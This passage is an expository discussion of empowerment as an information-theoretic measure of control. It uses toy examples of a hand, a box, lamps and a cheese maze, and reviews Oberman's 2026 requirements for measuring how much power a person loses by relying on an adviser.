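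Objective empowerment uses the environment's true probabilities and measures what the environment permits, while subjective empowerment uses the agent's beliefs about those probabilities. Either can be larger than the other. A hand that believed the misleading record of the clock and the lamp would have 0.531 bits of subjective empowerment over the lamp but no objective empowerment. If the hand had never discovered it could push the box, it would have no subjective empowerment over the box, despite having one bit of objective empowerment.

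True empowerment is what the agent can actually do, given its errors and its preferences. Wilson and colleagues have no way to calculate it, but they separate potential empowerment, in which the agent may choose any action, from actual empowerment, in which its goals narrow the choice. A footballer with the ball in front of an open goal could kick it anywhere, but one who wants to score has only one real option.

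The demonstration uses a maze in which an agent can go left, right or to a cue. One side has cheese and the other gives a shock, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. The cue shows where it is. At the start, going left and going right have the same expected results, so the agent has only two distinguishable options, entering a side or visiting the cue, and one bit of subjective potential empowerment. Its empowerment falls to zero if it enters a side, because it can't leave. After it visits the cue, all three actions have different predictable results and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits.

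The paper calls these values intermediate, low and high agency, but this reading is questionable. An agent that visits the cue and then takes the cheese goes from 1 to 1.585 to 0 bits while keeping the same goal and the same way of choosing. The number depends on the agent's situation and knowledge. The rise to 1.585 comes from knowledge alone, because an observer who already knew where the cheese was would calculate 1.585 bits from the start.

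Actual empowerment has the opposite fault. Wilson and colleagues note that an agent that likes cheese would always score zero because it always visits the cue and then goes to the cheese. It reasons well and gets what it wants, yet it scores the same as an agent stuck in a trap.

The result also depends on the sensor. In a standard software version of the maze, each observation combines position, reward and cue, giving 24 possibilities. Each action then leads to different observations, so empowerment is already at its maximum at the start. Wilson and colleagues built a simpler maze to avoid this, and suggest calculating empowerment only over outcomes the agent has preferences about. That would also exclude useless options, but it requires knowing the agent's preferences.

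### Steering, luck and getting what one wants

In August 2026, Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, set out four requirements for a measure of power. The paper concerns a person who relies increasingly on an adviser that can only send messages. A suitable measure must:

1. not depend on assumed probabilities for different goals;
2. measure the ability to make outcomes different, not how good the available outcomes already are;
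3. be zero if the adviser's messages have no effect, and match the power of someone acting directly if the person always obeys;
4. allow a subtraction that shows how much a person has lost.

According to Oberman, empowerment meets the first two requirements but fails the fourth. The ball illustrates the second requirement. Someone who wants the ball to have moved after ten steps will almost certainly get that outcome, but only by luck, so the hand's empowerment over the ball is zero. By contrast, a measure that averages the best attainable reward over many possible goals would give a high score to a state that gives the agent high rewards whatever it does.

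Empowerment also meets the third requirement in a simple case. Suppose a person beside the box pushes it only when an adviser recommends it, and follows that recommendation with probability ε. The adviser's empowerment over the box is 0 bits at ε = 0, 0.322 bits at ε = 1/2, and 1 bit at ε = 1, which is the empowerment of someone who pushes the box directly.

The failure on the fourth requirement is easy to reproduce. Suppose a person controls the hand and cares only about moving the box:

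| What the person can do in one step | Empowerment | Best chance of moving the box |
|---|---|---|
| Move the box or leave it | 1 bit | 100% |
| Switch a lamp on or off, but not move the box | 1 bit | 0% |
| Move the box or leave it, and set three lamps | 4 bits | 100% |

If the box is exchanged for a lamp, the person loses everything they care about, but their empowerment doesn't change. Losing the three lamps reduces their empowerment by three bits without taking away anything they want. Oberman's argument is therefore correct about losses to a particular person, and it is consistent with the counterexamples to empowerment that led others to measure the capability to achieve a list of goals.

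The argument does not count against empowerment as a measure of control, because control over a useless lamp is still control. The first and fourth requirements are compatible only because Oberman assumes that the person has one known utility function, so no distribution over goals is needed. A robot that has no task yet has no such function, so this kind of loss cannot be calculated for it.

A person can also get what they want without being able to guarantee it. In Oberman's smallest example, a person prefers a hard task to an easy one, but follows an adviser's recommendation in, say, 30 per cent of rounds and chooses for themselves in the rest. If the adviser always recommends the hard task, the person does it every time. But they can guarantee doing it in only 70 per cent of rounds, because the adviser could start recommending the easy task. Oberman measures the person's power by the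 best result they can guarantee whatever the adviser recommends.

For a person acting alone, Oberman first compares positions without using a single score. One position gives at least as much power as another if it allows every future that the other allows. Every consistent score must preserve this order, but the order leaves many pairs of positions unranked. For example, a rich person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can travel each have futures that the other lacks. Scoring such pairs requires a further input, such as a utility function. The hand that can only push the box and the switch that can only light the lamp have one bit of empowerment each, but which one a person would choose depends on whether they want the box moved or the lamp lit.
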